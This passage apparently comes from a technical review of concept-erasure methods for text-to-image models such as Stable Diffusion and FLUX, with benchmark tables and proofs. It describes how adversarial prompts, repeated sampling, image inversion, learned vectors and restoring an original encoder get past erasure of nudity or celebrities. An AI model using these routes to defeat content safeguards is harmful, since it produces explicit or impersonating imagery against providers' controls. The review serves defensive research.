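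Textual Inversion provides a rough control, since Gal and colleagues used it successfully to introduce particular objects that the model had no word for. A fitted vector can therefore produce new subjects, and DreamBooth shows that light fine-tuning can too. The tests in *Erased or Dormant?* include personalization with a few images, so they leave open whether the model relearned the erased objects. Relearning from scratch would be a less likely explanation if an erased object returned after fewer training steps than a comparable new one needed.

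Stable Diffusion 2.0 is an imperfect control for nudity, because Stability AI filtered explicit images out of its training data, though some may have remained. If the same inversion method reconstructed nude pictures as well with this denoiser as with an edited version 1.4 denoiser, its success on version 1.4 would be poor evidence that nudity had remained in the edited model. Version 2.0 also uses a different text encoder, so it would be best to use each model's own null embedding in this comparison.

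## Models with T5 encoders and transformer denoisers

Most of the experiments so far used a U-Net that receives a single CLIP encoder's output through cross-attention. Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Black Forest Labs' FLUX.1 combine CLIP with T5 and denoise with a transformer that has no separate cross-attention layers. If only one encoder is edited, the name "Van Gogh" can still influence the image through the other.

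### Two paths for the text

FLUX.1-dev, the version that erasure studies usually test, takes one vector from CLIP and a whole sequence of vectors from T5-XXL, as an appendix to *TEA* explains. The CLIP vector, called the pooled vector, is the output at the end marker. In each transformer block, a small network turns the pooled vector c and the denoising step t into two lists of numbers, γ and β, which rescale and shift the features x:

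x → (1 + γ(c, t)) ⊙ LayerNorm(x) + β(c, t)

LayerNorm brings the features to a standard scale, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. This operation is called modulation. Every location in the picture gets the same γ and β, so the pooled vector can make a kind of content more likely throughout the picture but can't place anything at a particular location.

T5's vectors take the other path. The denoiser cuts the compressed picture into small patches, represents each patch as a token, and joins these image tokens I to the text tokens T. *U-StyDiT* (2025) gives the attention formula for FLUX.1-dev:

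Attention([T; I]) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V

This has the same form as the cross-attention formula, but the queries, keys and values come from both text and image tokens. In a U-Net's cross-attention, image features attend to the text vectors, which don't change. Here the text tokens also attend to each other and to the noisy image. After a few blocks, the vector at "Van Gogh" therefore differs from the one T5 produced. It now includes information from other words and from the noisy image, so it also changes from one denoising step to the next.

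Stable Diffusion 3.5 works much the same way but has a third encoder, a larger CLIP model. Its denoiser also receives CLIP's token vectors in the sequence, alongside those from T5.

The model is still a composition, M = G ∘ τ, where τ now represents two or three encoders. Their weights remain separate from the denoiser's, but the functions of the encoders and the denoiser are less clearly divided. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, only the text encoder could compute how the words of a prompt relate to each other. A transformer denoiser can also compute some of these relations, so it could in principle form a representation of nudity from words that the encoder had represented fairly neutrally.

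The algebra that turned some cross-attention edits into encoder edits also does not apply to these models. It required all 16 layers of the U-Net to receive the same text vectors, so that one matrix A could replace the edit. In a transformer, only the first block receives text vectors directly from the encoders. Later blocks receive text vectors that already depend on the picture, so in general no change to the prompt embedding can reproduce an edit to those blocks' text weights.

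*Z-Erase* (2026) reports that Z-Image, a model with six billion parameters, processes text and image tokens in a single stream, whereas earlier erasure methods for FLUX relied on that model's separate branches for the prompt. With shared weights, replacing a matrix W with WA changes the result for every token, including image tokens. To change only how the model processes the text, an engineer must restrict the edit to the text positions or move it into the text encoder.

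### Why older methods transfer poorly

*EraseAnything++* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) explains why methods designed for Stable Diffusion struggle with FLUX. ESD, UCE and MACE mainly target cross-attention layers, which FLUX lacks. Attempts to adapt them leave "concept residue", the paper's term for a concept that is only partly removed.

Fan and colleagues also blame T5. Some erasure methods use similarity between text vectors to choose which concepts to protect. To test this approach with T5, they compared its vector for "nude" with those for its whole vocabulary of over 30,000 entries. The three closest were "lean", "deer" and "girl", whereas the synonyms they generated with language models included "naked" and "unclothed". They conclude that T5 is unreliable for judging the similarity of single words.

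The test shows that an engineer shouldn't choose anchors by cosine similarity in T5, but it doesn't show that T5 conveys a request for nudity poorly. CLIP's training directly adjusted cosine similarities and T5's didn't, so there is no reason to expect synonyms to have the highest cosine similarity in T5. FLUX doesn't use cosine similarity to compare T5's vectors. It learned its own projections of T5's output, and these could separate "nude" from "deer" very well.

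Another obstacle is that T5 embeddings are so large that an adaptive search for adversarial prompts takes a great deal of computation. Fan and colleagues count 256 × 4,096 numbers in each one, about 18 times as many as in a CLIP embedding.

They also tried to erase concepts by hand. In joint attention, each text token has a column of attention weights that determines how much it influences the other tokens. Setting a target word's column to zero removed the concept in simple prompts. It failed on misspellings such as "soccerrs" and "Nikke", because the filter didn't match them but the model still generated the concept.

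The measurements suggest that "failure" is too strong a word for some of the older methods. The table shows how many body parts NudeNet detected in images generated from the I2P prompts.

| Model | Detections | FID |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev, unedited | 605 | 21.32 |
| ESD-x | 506 | 23.08 |
| MACE | 256 | 24.15 |
| SalUn | 208 | 22.84 |
| AdvUnlearn | 203 | 22.37 |
| EraseAnything++ | 182 | 21.67 |
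| UCE | 173 | 30.71 |

UCE removed the most but did by far the most damage. AdvUnlearn came fairly close to the new method on both measures. The totals measure nudity only roughly, because 377 of the unedited model's 605 detections were armpits, bellies or feet.

The result for UCE also depends on who adapted it. *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* reports almost the opposite for FLUX, where UCE reduced the share of I2P images with nudity only from 4.49% to 3.27% and left the CLIP score on COCO captions essentially unchanged. UCE was designed for layers that FLUX lacks, so the two groups' versions of UCE probably edit different weights.

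### A denoiser edit on the text side

EraseAnything++ trains small LoRA adapters on the query and key projections for text tokens in FLUX's denoiser. These weights act on the text, as the key and value matrices do in a U-Net's cross-attention.

Its main loss adapts the ESD objective. FLUX predicts a velocity, the direction and speed at which the noisy grid should move towards a picture. The loss steers the velocity for the erased concept away from the original one. Another term reduces the attention from other tokens to the concept's name. To protect other content, Fan and colleagues keep the predictions for unrelated concepts fixed. They use a language model to choose some of these concepts, which avoids the problem with similarity in T5.

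Erasure and preservation can pull the weights in different directions. Let g_e be the direction that most improves erasure and g_p the one that most improves preservation. EraseAnything++ looks for the step d closest to g_e that satisfies

g_p · d ≥ −ε

where ε is the harm to preservation that it tolerates. The solution is

d = g_e + λg_p,  λ = max(0, (−g_p · g_e − ε) / ‖g_p‖²)

If the conflict is small, λ is zero and training follows g_e. Otherwise, the second term adds just enough of g_p to keep the harm at the limit. In practice, the method estimates λ from changes in the preservation loss, which avoids computing a second gradient.

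This preserves ordinary images well, but the edited model remains easy to attack. UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded 68.80% of the time, and ReFlux, another attack benchmark, 86.24%. Fan and colleagues write that their method, EraseAnything++, has the lowest attack success rate on every benchmark, but on Ring-A-Bell its rate was 22.93%, compared with 11.01% for ESD-x.

Other recent methods also leave FLUX's text encoders unchanged. *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) combines several single-concept erasers into one LoRA. *Differential Vector Erasure* (2026) needs no training and corrects the predicted velocity during generation with a vector computed from the erased concept and an anchor.

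### Editing CLIP and leaving T5 untouched

Lee and colleagues took two edited CLIP encoders, one from HiRM-R and one from Diff-QuickFix, and put each into FLUX.1-dev without further training. T5 and the denoiser stayed as they were. The table compares the results with those for edits to FLUX's denoiser.

| Method | Component changed | Ring-A-Bell, shortest prompts | Ring-A-Bell, longest prompts | MMA-Diffusion | I2P |
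|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | none | 88.42% | 87.37% | 25.40% | 4.49% |
| Diff-QuickFix | CLIP encoder | 57.89% | 64.21% | 12.20% | 4.44% |
| HiRM-R | CLIP encoder | 37.89% | 44.21% | 9.70% | 3.23% |
| ESD | denoiser | 41.05% | 32.63% | 7.10% | 2.93% |
| EraseAnything | denoiser | 29.47% | 26.32% | 6.60% | 2.64% |
| Concept Ablation | denoiser | 11.58% | 6.32% | 3.20% | 1.83% |

HiRM-R cut the attack success rate on the shortest prompts by more than half, even though its change reaches FLUX only through the pooled vector. That vector evidently matters a good deal for these prompts. The CLIP score on COCO captions stayed at 0.308.

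The remaining 37.89% doesn't measure T5's share. If the denoiser drew nudity only when both encoders' outputs signaled it, editing CLIP would stop every attack, even though T5's output was just as necessary. If either output were enough, editing CLIP would stop none. The actual percentages fit a set of 95 prompts, of which 84 succeeded before the edit and 36 after it. For those 36, T5 may have been enough by itself, or the edited CLIP vector may still have contributed. The attacks that the edit stopped needed CLIP's original vector, but they may have needed T5's output as well.

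A fair test would edit T5 while leaving CLIP intact, and then edit both. Fan and colleagues' experiment with attention columns comes closest to the first test. They stopped other tokens from attending to the target word's T5 token but left CLIP's pooled vector unchanged. The concept still disappeared from images generated from simple prompts, so the pooled vector alone was not enough to produce it in those examples.

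The choice of prompts probably exaggerates CLIP's importance. Ring-A-Bell and MMA-Diffusion use a CLIP encoder to find their prompts, and T5's encodings of those prompts may represent nudity less strongly than CLIP's. On I2P's real-user prompts, the same edit was much less effective, lowering the share of nude images by 28%. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, which has no T5, HiRM-R lowered it by 95%, from 17.80% to 0.96%. This suggests that T5 conveys much of the request when the prompt is in ordinary language, though the two models' denoisers also differ.

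Lee and colleagues treat the poor result for Diff-QuickFix as a sign that not every edited CLIP encoder transfers well. This may be because FLUX uses only CLIP's pooled vector, which is taken at the end marker and mixes information from the whole prompt. Diff-QuickFix targets only the last token of each term, whose vector Stable Diffusion 1.4 uses directly, while HiRM-R's loss includes the end marker.

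Editing the denoiser as well evidently blocked many of the requests that still got through when only CLIP had changed. When Lee and colleagues combined HiRM-R's encoder with EraseAnything's denoiser, the attack success rate on the shortest prompts fell to 3.16%. If each edit had blocked its usual fraction of attacks independently, about 12.6% would have succeeded. Combining HiRM-R with ESD or Concept Ablation also blocked more attacks than would be expected if the edits worked independently, although adding HiRM-R to Concept Ablation slightly raised the success rate on MMA-Diffusion, from 3.20% to 4.40%.

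### TEA: a game between the encoder and a discriminator

*TEA* edits every text encoder in a model, including T5. The edits are meant to make prompts for a concept indistinguishable from harmless ones before they reach the denoiser.

For nudity, the researchers asked a language model to write 50 explicit prompts and five harmless anchor prompts for each. One pair is "topless woman in garden" and "woman in floral summer dress in garden". A small network, the discriminator D, receives one token vector at a time and estimates the probability that it came from an explicit prompt. Its loss is

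L_D = mean over concept tokens of [−log D(h)] + mean over anchor tokens of [−log(1 − D(h))]

where h is a token's vector from the current encoder. Training then alternates. The discriminator learns to tell the two kinds of prompt apart, and the encoder learns to fool it by lowering

L_adv = mean over concept tokens of [−log(1 − D(h))]

The encoder could also fool the discriminator by making harmless prompts look explicit. A preservation loss discourages this by keeping each anchor vector pointing in its original direction:

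L_pres = mean over anchor tokens of [1 − cos(h_new, h_old)]

The encoder's total loss is a weighted sum of L_adv and L_pres. The token lookup table stays fixed, and training for Stable Diffusion 1.4 takes about five seconds.

Anchors also pass through the current encoder before reaching the discriminator. In a version that used fixed anchor vectors from the original encoder, the discriminator soon became too good for the encoder to learn much from it.

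The loss has to cover all the words in a prompt, including shared words such as "woman" and "garden", because self-attention carries the request to other positions, including earlier ones in T5. Aligning only the words that expressed nudity, instead of all the words, raised MMA-Diffusion's success rate in Stable Diffusion 1.4 from 1.20% to 28.30%, apparently because the denoiser could still get the request from the other positions. However, the narrower edit did less harm to ordinary pictures.

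The anchors don't have to replace the explicit word with something else. In another experiment, the researchers mostly deleted it, turning "naked woman standing at the beach" into "woman standing at the beach". The average attack success rate was 2.50%, compared with 1.14% for the original anchors. The small difference may be because some of the shortened prompts were still ambiguous, such as "a woman taking a bath".

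### A bound on what gets through

*TEA* also proves an upper limit on how often an edited model can draw the concept. The proof again uses h*(z), the probability that the denoiser draws the concept from embedding z. R_c is the average of h* over concept prompts and R_a is its average over anchor prompts, both computed with the edited encoder.

The proof then needs a measure of how different the two sets of embeddings are. Take a class H of yes-or-no classifiers that look at an embedding, and define

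d = 2 · max over η in H of |P_c(η(z) = 1) − P_a(η(z) = 1)|

Here P_c and P_a are probabilities for concept and anchor prompts. (Strictly, the maximum is a supremum, since no single classifier need reach it.) If no classifier in H can tell the two kinds of prompt apart, d is zero. The bound is

R_c ≤ R_a + d/2

To prove it, write each average as an integral. For a quantity between 0 and 1, the mean equals the area under the curve of how often it exceeds each threshold t:

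R_c = ∫₀¹ P_c(h*(z) > t) dt

The same holds for R_a, so

R_c − R_a = ∫₀¹ [P_c(h*(z) > t) − P_a(h*(z) > t)] dt

For any fixed t, the test of whether h*(z) exceeds t is a yes-or-no classifier. If H contains this classifier, the difference in brackets is at most d/2. Integrating over t from 0 to 1 gives the bound.

For example, suppose 1% of anchor prompts produce nudity, and even the best classifier outputs "yes" at most ten percentage points more often for explicit prompts than for anchor prompts. Then at most 11% of explicit prompts can produce nudity.

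TEA's loss has one part for each term. L_pres should keep R_a low, and L_adv should reduce d. The researchers also prove that, if the networks are flexible enough, the game has an equilibrium where the two sets of embeddings have the same distribution and d is zero.

The bound is correct but gives less protection in practice than it might seem to. H has to include classifiers that match the denoiser's own response to a whole prompt. TEA's discriminator is a two-layer network that processes one token at a time, so it could fail to separate two prompts that the denoiser still treats differently. The researchers found that TEA reduced separability, as measured by linear classifiers on averaged token vectors, but these classifiers are even weaker than the discriminator.

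R_c is also an average over a particular distribution of concept prompts, so the bound doesn't limit the worst case. An attacker can choose prompts that are rare or absent in that distribution. A low R_c doesn't mean that the denoiser has lost any information, because the edit leaves h* unchanged.

### Nudity, styles and ten celebrities

For nudity, the researchers used three collections of adversarial prompts: MMA-Diffusion, Ring-A-Bell and P4D. They compared TEA with DES, which also trains the text encoder, and SAFREE, which adjusts prompt embeddings during generation. Lower values are better except for the CLIP score, which is multiplied by 100 here.

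| Model and method | MMA-Diffusion | Ring-A-Bell | P4D | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, unedited | 93.20% | 98.13% | 86.40% | 31.45 |
| AdvUnlearn | 2.10% | 0.93% | 1.10% | 29.17 |
| DES | 1.50% | 0.93% | 1.10% | 30.48 |
| TEA | 1.20% | 0.00% | 2.21% | 30.72 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5, unedited | 43.30% | 37.97% | 47.11% | 32.25 |
| SAFREE | 23.10% | 26.58% | 25.62% | 31.88 |
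| DES | 17.70% | 32.91% | 23.97% | 32.12 |
| TEA | 5.40% | 6.33% | 10.74% | 31.13 |

On Stable Diffusion 1.4, TEA suppresses nudity about as well as the other encoder edits but does slightly less damage. Its advantage is much clearer on Stable Diffusion 3.5, though it also lowers the CLIP score there more than its competitors do. An encoder edit can evidently suppress most requests for nudity in a model that uses T5, as long as it changes T5 and both CLIP encoders. The researchers don't say how much each encoder contributed.

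The style tests used LPIPS to measure how much pictures changed after the edit. A good edit should change pictures in the erased style a lot and those in other styles very little. After TEA erased Van Gogh's style from Stable Diffusion 1.4, the change was 0.40 for his style and 0.18 for the others. In Stable Diffusion 3.5, TEA's scores were 0.46 and 0.26, while SAFREE changed other artists' styles more than Van Gogh's, at 0.49 against 0.41.

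The style of a second artist, Kelly McKernan, was harder to isolate. In Stable Diffusion 3.5, TEA changed images in McKernan's style by 0.39 LPIPS and images in other styles by 0.30. LPIPS also doesn't distinguish a missing style from a different composition, so these figures are weaker evidence of erasure than a style classifier would provide.

The celebrity results matter more, because earlier encoder-only experiments provided little evidence about real people. The experiments erased one, five or ten celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4, training a separate discriminator for each person. The group of ten included Angelina Jolie, Adam Driver and Anne Hathaway. A face classifier recognised the erased people in fewer than 1% of images in every case. Its accuracy on 100 other celebrities was 89.7% after one erasure and 82.6% after ten, compared with 89.8% on images from the original model.

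With TEA, at least 96.8% of images of erased celebrities still contained a detectable face, so the low recognition rate means that the model was drawing a person who no longer looked like the celebrity. ESD's low recognition rate was partly due to missing faces, since only 66.0% to 73.6% of its images contained a detectable one.

UnlearnDiffAtk recovered an erased identity in 4% of 50 images from the model with ten people erased. Its success rate was 6% against AdvUnlearn and DES, 76% against UCE and 92% against ESD. The attack works through the prompt, so the comparison favours encoder edits. The results are still fairly strong evidence that an encoder edit can suppress named people, at least in a model whose only text encoder is CLIP. Celebrity erasure was not tested on Stable Diffusion 3.5, so it is uncertain whether the same approach works when T5 also receives the name.

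### Both edited encoders in FLUX

FLUX.1-dev uses the smaller of Stable Diffusion 3.5's two CLIP encoders and the same kind of T5, so the researchers moved both edited encoders into FLUX without retraining them. NudeNet flagged so many clothed people in the resulting images that the researchers also ran LlavaGuard, a vision-language model that classifies images as safe or unsafe.

| Prompts | NudeNet, unedited FLUX | NudeNet, TEA | LlavaGuard, unedited FLUX | LlavaGuard, TEA |
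|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMA-Diffusion | 67.90% | 12.20% | 11.50% | 0.30% |
| Ring-A-Bell | 72.15% | 48.10% | 46.84% | 16.46% |
| P4D | 58.68% | 13.22% | 20.66% | 0.83% |

The encoders transferred well on two of the three sets, but NudeNet still flagged nudity for 48.10% of the Ring-A-Bell prompts. Some of these detections were false positives. FLUX renders skin in more photographic detail than Stable Diffusion 1.4, and the researchers found that bare shoulders and midriffs had triggered the detector.

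False positives can't fully explain the result, because Ring-A-Bell was also the hardest set when LlavaGuard classified the images, and some of the requested content still appeared. 35% of the original successes on Ring-A-Bell remained after the edit, compared with 3% for MMA-Diffusion and 4% for P4D.

The lack of retraining is unlikely to be the reason. TEA's losses use only the text encoders, and each encoder has its own discriminator and optimiser. Training the same two encoders "for FLUX" with the same settings would therefore give the same weights.

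FLUX's denoiser is a more likely cause, because the same edited encoders left an attack success rate of only 6.33% on Ring-A-Bell in Stable Diffusion 3.5. In the bound, moving the encoders to FLUX changes h* but not the embeddings, so R_a can rise. FLUX may show more skin even for the anchor prompts, or respond to small differences that don't affect Stable Diffusion 3.5. Running the anchor prompts through FLUX would help separate these possibilities.

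FLUX's lack of a second CLIP encoder could also matter. Stable Diffusion 3.5 gets edited vectors from that encoder, while FLUX relies on T5 for its whole token sequence. If TEA aligned T5 less thoroughly than CLIP, the weakness would be more visible in FLUX. Testing each edited encoder separately in Stable Diffusion 3.5 would show whether T5 is less thoroughly aligned.

The difference between TEA's 48.10% and HiRM-R's 37.89% doesn't show that editing T5 as well makes erasure worse. The unedited model scored 72.15% in one study and 88.42% in the other, so the studies evidently used different Ring-A-Bell prompts. The examples that *TEA* shows for Stable Diffusion 3.5 are grammatical sentences about paintings and sketches, which T5 should handle easily.

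### Looking for concepts inside the transformer

*Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers* searched for the blocks that matter most to a concept in PixArt-α, FLUX and SANA. Knowledge was concentrated in a few blocks in SANA but more widely spread in PixArt-α, so no single pattern seems to hold for all transformer denoisers.

In FLUX, intervening in the selected blocks affected celebrities, places and copyrighted characters more than animals, as measured with the vision-language model LLaVA. The researchers infer that FLUX encodes animals more diffusely. That may be right, but the categories also differ in how exact an image must be to remain recognisable. A small change to a face can make a celebrity unrecognisable, while a dog is still recognisable as a dog if its breed changes. The same amount of disruption could therefore produce a larger measured effect for celebrities even if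 FLUX encodes them no more locally than animals.

Joint attention also makes these experiments hard to interpret. The same blocks process a celebrity's name and generate the face, so an intervention that removes the likeness may have disrupted either process. To separate them, an experimenter could save the text tokens from an undisturbed run and restore them after each intervention. If the likeness was still missing, the block probably helped generate the image.

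*Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) looks for individual units instead. Its method, CeFlune, compares the model's activity for a prompt describing the concept with its activity for empty text. This comparison, like the weight scores Nguyen and colleagues computed against the null prompt, doesn't separate processing the word from generating the body.

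### Language models as text encoders

A general language model can also serve as the text encoder. TEA's bound would still apply, because it makes no assumption about how τ works, and its losses need only a vector for each token. But many language models process text from left to right, so a request would affect only later positions, as in CLIP. A larger encoder might also respond to more indirect descriptions of a person or a nude scene than 250 prompt pairs can cover. TEA's experiments covered only CLIP and T5, and even then the same edited encoders worked much better with one denoiser than with another.

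## Choosing which component to change

A developer who wants to remove a concept can edit the text encoder, the denoiser's cross-attention projections, the rest of the denoiser, or both networks. These options differ in how much compute they need, what side effects they have and how easily the result carries over to other models. The choice also depends on whether users can only send requests to a hosted model or can download the weights and replace parts of the model.

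### Training time and memory

The memory figures below come from *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection*. The times come from several studies that used different hardware, so they are only a rough guide.

| Method | Component changed | Time per concept | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diff-QuickFix | text encoder | under a second | 1.60 GB |
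| HiRM | text encoder | seconds | 1.60 GB |
| AdvUnlearn, fast version | text encoder | 3.4 hours | – |
| AdvUnlearn | text encoder | 21.8 hours | – |
| UCE | cross-attention | 10 minutes | 6.47 GB |
| MACE | cross-attention | – | 10.66 GB |
| ESD | denoiser | 1 hour | 16.30 GB |
| SalUn | denoiser | – | 19.90 GB |
| EraseDiff | denoiser | – | 28.92 GB |

Encoder edits include both the least compute-intensive and the slowest methods in the table. Diff-QuickFix and HiRM need little memory because their losses never use the denoiser. AdvUnlearn is slow because its loss and its search for adversarial prompts both use the denoiser.

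Zhang and colleagues report that each of AdvUnlearn's 1,000 iterations takes 78.57 seconds on one NVIDIA RTX A6000. The fast version replaces the 30-step search with a single step and takes 12.13 seconds per iteration, but erasure is somewhat weaker. The fast version has an attack success rate (ASR) for nudity of 28.87%, compared with 21.13% for the full version, and an FID of 19.92, compared with 19.34.

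A day on one graphics card is a small expense for a company that runs an image service, and the company pays it only once per concept. The cost matters more to a provider that has to remove new names every week, or to someone working on a home computer.

### Damage to other concepts

Lee and colleagues measured nudity erasure in Stable Diffusion 1.4 with the same attack, UnlearnDiffAtk, and the same COCO captions for every method.

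| Method | Component changed | ASR | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiRM-S | text encoder | 19.01% | 6.75 | 0.306 |
| Diff-QuickFix | text encoder | 53.52% | 6.96 | 0.289 |
| UCE | cross-attention | 35.21% | 9.77 | 0.306 |
| RECE | cross-attention | 21.83% | 29.65 | 0.277 |
| ESD | denoiser | 74.65% | 3.91 | 0.313 |
| EraseDiff | denoiser | 18.31% | 8.38 | 0.307 |
| SalUn | denoiser | 9.80% | 11.33 | 0.293 |

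Methods that edit the same component differ more from each other than the two groups do. HiRM-S, which edits the encoder, and EraseDiff, which edits the denoiser, have almost the same scores. SalUn resists the attack best but does more damage than either of them.

Even these figures depend heavily on the implementation. Zhang and colleagues left EraseDiff out of their own nudity comparison because its FID was over 100, which means its ordinary pictures were badly damaged. The two studies may compute FID against different reference images, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

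A method can also score well on COCO captions while damaging related concepts. On UnlearnCanvas, EraseDiff kept only 73.91% accuracy on other styles after erasing one, compared with 92.67% for HiRM-S. The choice of harmless prompts also affects the scores of encoder edits. In Hu and colleagues' comparison of seven methods, AdvUnlearn's FID rose from 48.6 on COCO captions to 84.3 on harmless prompts from Civitai, the worst of the seven. SafeText, which also edits the encoder, had the best FID on both sets, at 28.4 and 32.4.

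Editing the text encoder may damage a model by drawing the embeddings of different prompts closer together. *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) tracks how spread out the embeddings are during training. With DES, an encoder-based method, the spread dropped sharply at first and then partly recovered. The paper also finds that several safety methods make models worse at prompts about spatial relations, such as one object being to the left of another. It attributes this to the distorted embeddings and proposes a method that keeps the spread almost constant. The explanation is plausible, since a denoiser can't distinguish two arrangements if their embeddings are nearly the same. But the proposed method may differ from DES in other ways, so comparing the two may not isolate the effect of the spread.

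Whichever component a developer changes, they should test the edit on the concepts closest to the erased one and on prompts with several objects.

### Reuse across models

A clearer advantage of editing the encoder is that the edit can be reused. In their survey, Xie and colleagues describe encoder edits as lightweight and often compatible across models, because many models use CLIP. A provider that offers several versions of Stable Diffusion could install one edited encoder in all of them. A denoiser edit is harder to share, because each version has its own denoiser weights.

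*PromptGuard* (2025) trains an extra vector that the system adds to the user's prompt at the encoder's input, leaving both networks unchanged. The vector trained for Stable Diffusion 1.4 can be used unchanged in version 1.5, which has the same encoder, although the paper doesn't guarantee identical results. That caution is sensible, because AdvUnlearn's encoder helped much less in DreamShaper than in Stable Diffusion 1.5.

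Sometimes a developer can reuse a method in another model but has to repeat the training. Hu and colleagues applied SafeText to five more models, including SDXL. In those models, it removed 90.2% to 95.0% of exposed body parts on unsafe I2P prompts, compared with 99.0% in Stable Diffusion 1.4. These results show that the training objective works in other models, but not whether one edited encoder can be moved between them.

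*Keep It CALM* (2026) removes a shared "unsafe" component from prompt embeddings and compares the effect in CLIP, T5 and OpenCLIP. In all three, embeddings of unsafe prompts changed most, while harmless prompts, including those close to unsafe subjects, kept more of their original meaning. The size of these changes differed between encoders, so a developer could reuse the approach but would have to fit it to each one.

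### Hosted services that accept only text

Lee and colleagues intend HiRM for services whose provider controls the model. Users of such a service can't replace the encoder or give the denoiser an embedding directly. Every request passes through the edited weights, so the edit can hold to the extent that it resists adversarial prompts. The denoiser can still draw the concept, but this matters little to the provider if no prompt makes it do so.

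A user of such a service could mount an attack much like SneakyPrompt, which needs only the pictures that the model returns. In tests by Hu and colleagues, SafeText, an encoder edit, removed 98.4% of exposed body parts under this attack. SafeGen, a denoiser edit, removed 96.0%, AdvUnlearn 92.5% and ESD 79.2%. A denoiser edit such as SafeGen can therefore do better than an encoder edit such as AdvUnlearn, even when the attacker can only enter prompts and see the resulting images.

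UnlearnDiffAtk has higher success rates, such as 19.01% against HiRM-S, but they apply less directly because the attack needs the model's weights. They become relevant if the provider uses an edited model that anyone can download, because an attacker could then search for prompts on a private copy and send the successful ones to the service.

Users can also repeat a request, and each attempt normally starts from different noise. If a prompt has a 1% chance of producing the concept, the chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is

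1 − 0.99ⁿ

which reaches 50% after 69 attempts. An ASR based on one picture per prompt can therefore make a service look safer than it is.

*Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026) tests a method that adaptively samples the starting noise during erasure training. With ESD, the method lowered the success rate of Ring-A-Bell attacks from 45.68% to 35.55%.

A provider can also add defences outside the model, such as limiting repeated requests and running a classifier on every finished picture. The classifier can catch nudity however the user asked for it. Users can get around such filters too, as Xie and colleagues point out, but the filters fail for different reasons than an edited encoder does.

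### Downloadable weights

If a model's weights are downloadable, a user can undo encoder-only erasure by putting the original encoder back, so the erasure protects only people who leave the edited encoder in place. It can still be useful, for example to a school that installs an edited model to keep nudity out of pupils' pictures and has no reason to undo the edit.

The original encoder is often easy to find, even when the developer has never published the whole model unedited. If a new model used OpenAI's public CLIP encoder, as Stable Diffusion 1.4 does, but its developer released it only with that encoder edited, users could swap OpenAI's original back in. They couldn't do this with an edited denoiser, because nobody outside the company would have the original. A developer could give the encoder similar protection by training it jointly with the denoiser, as Rombach and colleagues did,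 and keeping the unedited version private.

If a model is already public, editing either component doesn't change the copies people have downloaded, so it protects only those who use the new version.

*Erased or Dormant?* (2025) found that further fine-tuning can also reverse denoiser edits made with UCE and ESD. A denoiser edit is still harder to undo than an encoder edit, because a user can restore the original encoder without any training. The study covers only two fairly early methods, so newer ones may be harder to reverse.

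A developer who hasn't yet trained the denoiser can filter the training pictures instead. Hu and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 2.1 as an example. On unsafe I2P prompts, its pictures showed 78.0% fewer exposed body parts than version 1.4's, a smaller reduction than they found for ESD or SafeText. They suggest that such a model can still produce nudity by combining parts of harmless pictures. Version 2.1 is a weak test of filtering, however, because Stability AI had relaxed its filter by then and had also changed the text encoder.

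### When users supply a picture or a vector

Many image services accept pictures as well as text. In image-to-image editing, the system adds noise to the user's picture, and the denoiser removes it, guided by a prompt. With less noise, more of the picture remains and the text has less influence. A system can also accept an image prompt, a reference picture that a separate image encoder turns into vectors for the denoiser. Editing the text encoder doesn't change those vectors.

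Weng and colleagues tested three denoiser edits on such inputs. They erased each of ten everyday subjects, such as airplanes, cats and trucks, from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and used an object detector to check whether the subjects still appeared in the generated images. For the image-based tests, they took images generated by the unedited model and inverted them to find starting noise, once using the edited model and once using the unedited one. The edited model then generated a new image from that noise.

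| Input to the edited model | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 26.5% | 18.5% | 15.0% |
| Ring-A-Bell prompt | 66.7% | 36.9% | 14.8% |
| Vector fitted on the edited model | 91.1% | 90.4% | 56.0% |
| Vector fitted on the unedited model | 41.2% | 35.7% | 12.4% |
| Noise found with the edited model, null prompt | 92.9% | 94.9% | 94.4% |
| Noise found with the unedited model, null prompt | 57.3% | 95.2% | 79.0% |

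The high percentages for noise found with the edited model are weak evidence of what that model has stored, because inversion can reproduce even a subject the model hasn't learned. The last row is more informative because it involves two different models. UCE's 95.2% makes sense, since UCE mainly changes the response to the erased name, which the null prompt doesn't contain. ESD's lower figure suggests that changing the denoiser can interfere with a picture even without a prompt, though the mismatch between the two models may have spoiled some pictures instead.

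None of these tests includes a method that changes only the text encoder. Such a method adds no protection under the null prompt if the system keeps the original null embedding.

A prompt that names the concept restores some of that protection, because the edited encoder steers the picture towards something else. HiRM-S, for example, usually prevented the denoiser from finishing an erased object when the prompt named it. Similarly, in tests by Weng and colleagues, the null prompt brought back more erased subjects than the subjects' own names did.

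Learned vectors are another exception to the text-only setting. Zhang and colleagues report that CCE, which learns such a vector, had an attack success rate of 39.44% for nudity against AdvUnlearn, while PEZ, which looks for real tokens, had a rate of only 3.52%. A service that lets users upload learned vectors is therefore considerably easier to attack than one with only a text box.

A provider that accepts pictures needs a defence beyond the text encoder. It can train the denoiser on pictures, as Xiang and colleagues did, which made text-free attacks on Van Gogh's style fail. It can also use Weng and colleagues' IRECE during generation. IRECE uses cross-attention to find the part of the unfinished picture that matches the erased concept, replaces that part with noise and lets the denoiser continue. In tests with noise found using the edited model and a null prompt, IRECE reduced the share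 of pictures showing the erased subject from 92.9% to 35.1% for ESD and from 94.9% to 54.4% for UCE.

IRECE needs an embedding of the concept's name to find the right part of the picture. A provider that edits the encoder would have to save the original embedding, because the edited encoder might map the name to the anchor concept instead.

### Changing both components

On FLUX.1-dev, Lee and colleagues combined HiRM-R's CLIP encoder with each of three denoiser edits. The last column below shows the expected success rate if the two edits in each pair worked independently.

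| Prompts | Denoiser edit | Alone | With HiRM-R | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring-A-Bell, shortest | ESD | 41.05% | 12.63% | 17.6% |
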